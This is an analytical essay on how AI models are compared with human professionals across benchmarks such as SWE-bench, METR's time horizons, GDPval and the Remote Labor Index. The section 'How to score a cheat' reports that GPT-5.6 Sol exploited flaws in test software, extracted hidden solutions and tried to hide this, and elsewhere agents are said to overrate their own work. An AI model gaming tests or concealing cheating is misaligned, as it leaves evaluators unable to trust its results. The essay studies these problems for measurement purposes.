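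These 138 problems were unusually hard for o3, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower. But the 82 faulty problems (59.4% of 138) make up about 16% of the benchmark. Even if all the other problems were sound, a programmer who solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room to measure real improvement.

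A model that has memorized the original fix can pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's ID.

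These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. The models' advantage over people could be large, since a skilled programmer new to the project would have to guess the missing name. A programmer who had worked on Django might remember it, so human results can be contaminated too. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it.

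### "Sort you out bro"

Sometimes the people in a comparison are hardly trying. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers and 22% of the physicians' to be good or very good. They found 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'.

Collins (2024) read the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers for *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words, and ChatGPT's averaged 211. When someone from a family opposed to vaccines asked where to find information, the physician's whole answer was "See your general practitioner. They’ll understand and will sort you out bro."

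The study compared a chatbot with doctors replying to strangers on a forum, presumably in spare moments. The chatbot's lead is useful to know for someone who would otherwise post on that forum, because the doctors were replying under their normal conditions there. It is poor evidence of what the same doctors could write, or of how they treat their own patients. To test ability, researchers would pay the doctors, tell them that raters will judge quality and empathy, and ask for answers about as long as the chatbot's.

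Collins, however, points out that people discussing whether AI should replace human decisions often imagine an ideal doctor with excellent bedside manner, and most real doctors fall short of that. A baseline in which everyone is rested, well paid and fully briefed could make an AI look inferior even when it is better than the service people actually get.

Performance pay seems to raise scores, though perhaps only slightly. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions alone and with a chatbot, ran one trial without performance incentives and another with them. Average accuracy was higher with incentives in 19 of 27 combinations of test, model and answering method. If the combinations were independent, chance would produce 19 or more about 3% of the time. They probably weren't independent, because the same people would appear in several, so the evidence is weaker than that.

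### People who won't work without AI

To measure how well people do unassisted, researchers also need to keep participants from using AI. *ChatBench* had participants promise repeatedly not to use outside tools and warned them that breaking the promise could affect their pay. Researchers who test people online without such precautions may be comparing an AI system's answers with answers that also came from AI.

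Professionals willing to work without AI are becoming hard to find. In August 2025, METR began an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, who had to do some tasks without it. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI.

Reliance on AI also affects human baselines. Developers who still volunteer to work without AI may be those who depend on it least, so they might do better unaided than a typical developer would. Those who use AI every day may be out of practice without it, so an unassisted baseline would measure them below their usual performance. Testing programmers without AI may soon seem as artificial as testing accountants without calculators.

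*AppSci-Bench* took the opposite approach. The people in its baseline had a soft limit of four hours per task to build an AI agent, and they could use Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent they competed against also ran on Opus 4.8, with a limit of three hours. The comparison therefore measured roughly what a person adds to the model.

People with the model averaged 58% over the seven tasks and the agent alone averaged 54%, but with two people per task, that gap could easily be luck. People scored higher at checking supplier invoices (99% to 72%), while the agent scored higher at making slides (70% to 54%). The agent's figures average three successful builds per task, so any failed builds don't lower its scores.

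People and models differed more clearly in how they worked. Each task had a simulated business user who revealed requirements only when asked. People uncovered 83% of these requirements, while Opus 4.8 uncovered 59% and no model uncovered more than 65%. Asking the user better questions may be a good part of what people contributed.

If a person using AI beats an agent working alone, that doesn't show that people are better at the task, because the AI may have done most of it. An agent that beats people working without AI has surpassed them in the usual sense, but an employer whose staff all use AI learns little from that result. Testing the same people with and without AI, alongside the agent alone, would show how the agent compares with each, if enough of them agreed to work without AI.

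## Measuring agents by how long the work takes people

METR uses skilled people mainly to measure how hard a task is, by timing how long they take to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

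The main advantage of measuring tasks by how long they take people is that very different models can be compared on one scale. Exam-style benchmarks don't allow this, because nobody can say how much harder one is than another. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-2 at tasks that take people about two seconds and GPT-5 at tasks that take about three hours.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

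METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from RE-Bench, from a larger collection called HCAST, and from a set of short tasks. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take people a few seconds. Speeding up a Python program for testing trades takes about eight hours, and fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30. Every task must be self-contained and have a result that a computer can check.

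According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on the tasks are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR has them work as fast as they can.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, leaving out failed attempts. Suppose four programmers try a task. One finishes in an hour, another in four hours, and the other two give up. The geometric mean of one and four is two, so this is a two-hour task, even though half the programmers failed. It would have the same length if the other two had also finished, one in an hour and the other in four.

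Leaving out failures probably makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who failed would presumably have needed more time. METR expects an error in the other direction, because its participants know nothing about the project in advance and so take longer than professionals who do similar work every day. METR (2026) timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26.

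METR then picks a harness for each model, tunes it on a separate small set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the suite. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\right)}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. Because of the logarithm, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds as lengthening it from eight hours to 16.

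The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons on METR's original suite as 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the two horizons determine $b$:

$$b = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)} \approx \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.41.$$

For a task that takes people two hours, the curve then predicts

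$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-0.41 \times \log_2(289/120)\right)} \approx 0.63.$$

On this curve, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by only about a third, so Opus 4.5 should still complete about one in three 16-hour tasks, but it should also fail 3 or 4% of one-minute tasks. Extending the curve to a success rate of 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

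Because slopes differ, which model is ahead can depend on the success rate a reader needs. A model with a 50% horizon of only two hours but a $b$ of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 46 minutes and would complete 88% of half-hour tasks, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5. Someone who wants to hand over short jobs without checking them would do better with this model, despite its shorter 50% horizon.

A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. When it looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

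### Sixteen hours of whose time?

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. A set of separate short tasks also doesn't count as a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the work.

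A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent is better than most people at 16-hour tasks. Whether it is depends on how often people succeed at the same tasks. An agent that succeeds half of the time is less reliable than METR's specialists if 90% of them can complete such a task, but more reliable if only 30% can. The horizon is 16 hours in both cases, because the human times include only successful attempts.

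METR could get closer to comparing agents with people by fitting the same curve to the people's attempts, including failures, to calculate a time horizon for people. Failures would need careful interpretation, because a person who gives up to do better-paid work hasn't shown that the task was too hard.

If "most humans" means most adults, the time horizon is hardly necessary. Almost nobody can fix a robot's control algorithm, so an agent that sometimes can is better at it than most people. This is unimpressive, just as it is unimpressive that a beginner in Finnish knows more Finnish than most people.

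METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need far less time. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If METR's participants were twice as slow as typical specialists, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. But the growth rate would stay the same, unless the bias differed between short and long tasks. This is possible, since METR mostly estimated how long the long tasks take.

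### Five tasks at the top

METR's estimates for some leading models show how quickly the horizon has grown, and how much less precise the estimates have become:

| Model | 50% horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
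| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are from January 2026, before METR's correction in March of a mistake in its fitting that affected its measurements. The last row is from Lee's April article.

The wide interval for Opus 4.6 comes from a shortage of tasks it couldn't do. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent succeeds at everything, a larger $h$ always fits the data better, and the best estimate is infinite. Lee contrasts this with ordinary benchmarks, where the scores of strong models cluster just below the maximum. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

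In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Five people's attempts at the same task would cost at least $40,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

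The choice of tasks affects the estimates even for models well below the ceiling. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to random noise. The new estimates shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. A horizon therefore depends on both the model and the tasks, and a change in tasks can account for part of an apparent speed-up.

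On November 20, 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title states its main finding. The update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and are given without a margin of error, so "a week" is best treated as a rough estimate.

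The same update includes some tasks that do compare models with people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, citing *MIT Technology Review*. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The original suite left such tasks out because a computer can't easily check the work.

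### How to score a cheat

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's tests than any other publicly tested model. It exploited flaws in the test software, extracted solutions it wasn't meant to see, and then tried to hide what it had done. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR handles the cheating.

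Counting cheated runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes, and leaving them out would normally give something in between. The estimates differ by a factor of about 24 because few tasks are long enough to put an upper limit on the horizon, so changing the results on a handful of them moves the whole curve.

No scoring rule can show how well Sol would have done on these runs without cheating, because a model that copies the hidden solution to a 20-hour task may or may not have been able to solve it on its own. METR considers none of the figures a reliable measure of Sol's ability, although it believes Sol is not much more capable than other leading models.

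Counting cheating as failure seems the fairest rule for comparing Sol with people, since a programmer who copied the answers would presumably not get credit either. Under that rule, the relevant figure would be 11.3 hours. But it could greatly underestimate Sol's ability, and a client who enforces a ban on cheating might get better work from Sol than the figure suggests.

### A ring, a floor plan and a flat line

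The time horizon depends on the assumption that work that takes people longer is also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model succeeds on METR's own tasks.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* checked the assumption on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects such as redesigning a ring or drawing a floor plan. The researchers grouped the projects by how long each had taken the original professional. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

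If success doesn't fall with length, the 50% horizon stops making sense. Suppose two models each succeed on 16% of ten-hour projects. For the first, $b$ is 0.05, so success falls very slightly with length, and the formula puts the 50% horizon at about four microseconds. For the second, $b$ is −0.05, so success rises very slightly with length, and the curve reaches 50% at about 11 million years. Yet the two models would perform almost identically on any project a client might order.

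The Center for AI Safety attributes the flat line to the mix of work. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional, but current models still can't do it. Some digital art and programming takes a person hours and a model minutes.

This is good evidence against using one time horizon for all remote work, but weaker evidence against using one within a field. Longer ring designs could be harder than shorter ones, and the pattern could still disappear when the researchers pool them with music and programming. Even the best model succeeded on fewer than one project in six, so each group has few successes from which to estimate a slope. The Center for AI Safety accepts that the assumption is accurate for coding.

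METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already examined other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though with less robust data for many of them. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, which could mean minutes for one kind of work and weeks for another.

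### Two-to-four-hour jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for work that its researchers actually hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, groups the tasks by how long they would take a person and estimates how often agents completed them without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

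Here success falls with length, so METR's formula is at least reasonable to apply. Placing each rate at the logarithmic midpoint of its range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a $b$ of about 0.46 for October, close to the value for Opus 4.5, and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of 50 minutes for March. These horizons are rough because each month has only two data points.

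The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to the agents' ability. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. They may also have delegated harder work as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some real progress. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks.

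The published rates don't include human success rates, so we can't tell whether 46% is worse than most people would do. Research code fails for researchers too. OpenAI's staff do seem to value the agents. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But they are hardly neutral, and they were choosing an assistant rather than someone to do a task alone.

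### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's data and a similar chart by Google that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do. He finds that on real work inside the two companies, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for malfunctioning tools and tasks that are ambiguous or impossible.

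Naam then compares these lengths with what benchmarks would predict. METR hasn't published horizons for every recent model, so he uses a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points on this index. The predicted horizon is about nine hours at OpenAI, which is 33 times the real figure, and the prediction for Google is 41 times the real figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts imply. His explanation is that benchmarks favor tasks with a clear right answer, and real work is messier.

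METR agrees with much of this. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. In its own research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

METR's best reply is that the two sets of hours measure different things. METR's hours are for people new to the project, while OpenAI's are probably for people who know their code well. Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than METR's participants. If OpenAI's researchers are ten times faster, a nine-hour METR task would take them less than an hour, and the unexplained gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, which is still large.

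Flawed tasks also distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose Opus 4.5 follows the curve from METR's original suite, but 15% of the tasks are impossible because of bad instructions or broken tools. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 27 minutes to 2.5, while its 50% horizon falls only from 289 minutes to about 157. Naam adjusts for such tasks and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but a modest error in the adjustment can change the 80% horizon a lot.

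The benchmarks look somewhat better at 50%. If Astra's work week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is around 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. The evidence on growth changes even more. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 between March and October. That means it doubled every five months, which is not dramatically slower than every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. So Naam seems to be right that agents are becoming dependable much more slowly than the famous chart suggests, while the tasks they can sometimes do are getting longer at roughly the rate METR measured.

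METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI development roughly doubled in speed within a year is compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Naam responds that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. But even if METR is right, most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and an assistant that needs a correction every quarter of an hour can still save its user a great deal of time.

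OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by giving a random sample of the delegated tasks to both its own researchers and outside programmers. Comparing the two groups' times would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the code. Recording how many tasks they completed would give a human success rate, which is missing from both METR's chart and Naam's.

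## Judging finished work against professionals

A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it can't check whether an engagement ring looks right. In one freelance project, the client asked for a new 3D model of an existing ring, with its rectangular stone replaced by a marquise cut (pointed at both ends), and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier AI models had, but the claws holding the stone were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety judged that the ring would not pass as finished work.

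Researchers have three main ways to score such work. They can show experts the agent's version and a professional's without labels and ask which is better. They can ask whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Or they can check how many requirements it meets on a list, called a rubric. Fable 5's ring would probably lose the blind comparison, and it failed the client's test. It might still pass a rubric that listed the cut, the metals and the files.

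### A draw at 60%

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, covers the 44 mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in the largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a price quote or a report on an insurance claim. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared this product with a model's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

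On this measure, a score of 50% is worse than a draw. If a share $t$ of comparisons end in a tie and the two sides split the rest equally, the model's win-or-tie rate is

$$\frac{1-t}{2}+t=\frac{1+t}{2}.$$

One version of GPT-5.2 tied with the professionals in 21% of comparisons. If ties count as wins, a model with that tie rate would score 60.5% if it were evenly matched with the professionals. A model that scored 50% would win 29% of its comparisons and lose 50%.

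Disagreement among the judges, by contrast, makes a strong model look weaker. Two experts agreed on 71% of verdicts. Ignoring ties, if each expert independently picks the better product with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, so 71% agreement implies that each picks correctly about 82% of the time. A model that was truly better on 87% of tasks would then win only 74% of its comparisons. This calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, though some surely reflect differences in taste. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, since Grok, for example, occasionally mentioned its own name.

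*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects took a person 29 hours on average, although half took less than about 11.5. An evaluator reads the client's brief, examines the freelancer's work and the agent's, and decides whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". At 50%, a client who gave the agent one of these projects at random would have an even chance of getting usable work.

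This is more lenient than a blind comparison in one respect. A logo slightly less attractive than the freelancer's would lose the comparison, but a client might still accept it.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among the evaluators, who decide by majority vote in groups of three. This doesn't show that the evaluators could tell good projects from bad ones, though they may have been able to. Almost all of the agents' work failed, so two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. The figure also isn't directly comparable to GDPval's 71% agreement, because judges who guessed on GDPval would agree only about half of the time.

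Mercor's benchmark APEX-Agents uses rubrics to grade agents on 480 tasks created by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). In one, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. A model compares the agent's work with the rubric. The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026), so a score of 50% means that its work on half of the tasks had no faults the rubric could detect. If each task had ten independent criteria, an agent that met each one 93% of the time would pass only about half of the tasks.

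Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics too, but found that design work could satisfy every line and still fall short of professional standards.

### One professional per task

None of these scores measures the share of professionals that a model outperforms. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare the model's work with one professional's on each task, usually a different professional each time, so the results don't show where the model would rank among a hundred accountants. APEX-Agents doesn't compare the model's work with a professional's. Experts did a sample of its tasks, but only to measure how long they take.

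The professionals are also unlikely to be typical. OpenAI required at least four years' experience and a record of promotion. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and sold the researchers samples of their past work. They presumably left out their weakest work, and the researchers kept only 240 of 550 projects. A model evenly matched with OpenAI's experts would be near the median of their occupation if the experts are typical, but better than about 80% of it if they typically do better work than 80% of their peers.

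On the Remote Labor Index, the original freelancer's work counts as a success by definition, but a second freelancer with the same brief and no client to ask about it could also easily produce work that the evaluators would reject. Professionals might fail many APEX-Agents tasks as well, since the twelve accountants in Mercor's own study averaged 37% under strict scoring.

Researchers could find out whether an AI agent surpasses most professionals by giving a dozen or more of them the same tasks as the agent and having judges grade all the work without being told who produced it. The judging alone would be expensive. Comparing one model with 12 professionals on GDPval's 220 tasks would take 2,640 hours at an hour per comparison, even with only one judge for each.

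### 74%, 30% and 4%

In February 2026, the best scores on these three tests of professional work were so far apart that someone could have cited them to show that AI had overtaken professionals or that it was nearly useless. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, compared how the developers had built the three tests:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
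|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and law | Mostly design, video, audio and other media |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for models | Mostly real freelance jobs |
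| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files too | Only what the task needs |
| Judge | Experts | A model with a rubric | People taking a client's view |

The same model, Opus 4.6, scored 30% on one and 4% on another, so the gap can't come only from comparing different models.

Task length explains little of the difference in scores between benchmarks. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet its best score was well below GDPval's. Within the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for models than shorter ones.

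Subject matter and file types probably explain most of the gap in results between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A GDPval task typically ends in a document or spreadsheet. A freelance project may require a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, or an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Models handled pictures, sound and video much less well than text. This explanation only partly fits the few projects on which early agents succeeded. Those included reports and data retrieval, but also logos and sound effects, which a model can make with a single call to an image or audio generator.

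The choice of tasks also affected the scores. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end development, the programming behind websites. Coding agents are good at back-end development, so excluding it probably lowers the automation rate. The study also left out jobs that require talking to the client, which probably raises the rate. The APEX-Agents team used models' responses to make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham don't know how far this moved the tasks from ordinary office work.

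GDPval is also easier because its prompts contain the whole context. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it, performance fell. APEX-Agents instead puts the relevant documents in a folder with duplicates and files from unrelated projects, as an office might. Brand and Burnham also estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks involve forecasting a period that has since passed. For example, one task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that those months are over.

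Harnesses limited the models more on some benchmarks than on others. Early agents on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little relevant software. They ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable substitutes. APEX-Agents gave models 79 tools, many of them simple wrappers around software that the models probably knew how to use directly. On GDPval, the models were set up much as customers would use them. Claude worked through its ordinary website, and OpenAI's models could search the web and run code.

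A better prompt was enough to improve GPT-5's results on GDPval. The model had been putting stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. A general instruction to check its work and look at the finished pages eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

Because these differences occur together, nobody can say how many points each is worth. APEX-Agents and GDPval cover fairly similar work, so APEX-Agents scores were probably lower mainly because of its all-or-nothing rubric and deliberate difficulty. Experts could check this inexpensively by comparing some of the failed APEX-Agents answers with professionals' answers. If they often preferred the model's, the 30% figure would reflect the rubric more than the model's ability.

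The February scores are for models that their makers have since replaced. OpenAI now has an internal successor to GDPval. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on GDPval v2 by 6.2 percentage points. That gain shows that the newer model did better, but without the scores themselves, we can't tell how either model compares with professionals.

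### From six projects to 38

The Remote Labor Index has the clearest record of progress since then. When it launched in October 2025, the agent Manus led with 2.5%, about six of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In the next round, less than eight months after the launch, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about 38 projects.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an earlier result for Fable 5 that left out some projects. If Fable 5 had failed all of those, its score would still have been 14.6%. Scale AI gives no confidence intervals, but the usual formula for a proportion gives roughly 12 to 21% for Fable 5 and 1 to 5% for the first leader. Chance in the selection of projects therefore can't explain the rise, but it could easily explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

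The models also had far better working conditions by then:

| | At launch | Latest round |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per project | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little relevant software installed | Over 30 professional programs |
| Review before delivery | None described | A second agent acts as a demanding client |

Anthropic's models now run in Claude Code and OpenAI's run in its coding agent, Codex, with an added tool for operating programs by mouse and keyboard. The Center for AI Safety added a reviewing agent because agents tend to overrate their own work. The reviewing agent opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the money runs out.

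Many of the early failures look fixable with better conditions, but others may not be. Scale AI found that 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing, 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files, and 45.6% were of poor quality. These categories overlap because a project could fail in more than one way. Some of the poor-quality work was childlike, and more time might not have improved it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software, according to Brand and Burnham, and still scored only about 4%.

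Comparing models in the latest round gives a rough upper limit on how much the new conditions contributed. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same software, so the 7.5 points between them come mainly from the model. The other 5.8 of the 13.3 points gained since launch are Opus 4.8's lead over the first leader. Even if that lead came entirely from the new conditions, they would account for only 44% of the rise.

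The estimate assumes that good conditions help every model equally, but they may help a stronger model more because it can act on the reviewer's criticism. Fable 5 also had three times the budget, but its higher prices would have used up much of the extra money, and the Center for AI Safety set both budgets so that few projects would reach them. Comparisons of this kind would be unnecessary if somebody ran one of the 2025 models under the new conditions.

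The larger budget matters to an employer in any case. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a project done by a freelancer. The actual cost must have been lower, since most projects stayed under the limit. But the client would still have to review about six deliveries to find each usable one.

### A pretty picture of a broken model

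Looking through deliveries takes so much time that researchers would like to have a model do it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens the human and AI work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the latter. It set the judge's threshold using four earlier models, so that the judge accepted about 3% of their work, as people had. Then it applied the same threshold to newer models:

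| | People accepted | Automated judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a picture that looked good, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and current agents are bad at operating 3D software. An AI judge therefore has much the same weaknesses as the agents it judges.

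Matching people's overall acceptance rate on earlier agents' work was also a weak form of calibration, because a judge can accept 3% of the work, as people do, and still accept the wrong 3%. If the judge relies on how finished the work looks, its threshold will seem right as long as few deliveries look finished. Once newer agents produce polished pictures of broken models, the judge will accept many more faulty deliveries.

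The reviewing agent in the new harness may have made this worse. It sends work back until the work passes its review, so the remaining faults are disproportionately ones that an AI misses. An automated judge would then miss many of them too.

The judge still ranked the models nearly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), so it can help show whether a new model improves on the last one. But it is of little use for comparing a model with professionals, which depends on the score itself and not just the ranking. No fixed correction would solve this, because the judge's figure was 2.9 times too high for GPT-5.5, 2.3 times too high for Opus 4.8 and about right for the earlier models.

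OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate at which the experts agreed with one another. This is respectable for a faster and cheaper judge, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. The 66% is also an average over models from 2025, and the freelance results show how quickly such a figure can go out of date.

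Automated judging makes more sense on APEX-Agents, where most answers are text and the rubric lists specific facts. Checking whether a memo gives the right valuation is much easier than checking a bathroom. But small judging errors still add up when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. A judge that wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria an answer had met would fail about 18% of perfect answers to tasks with ten criteria.

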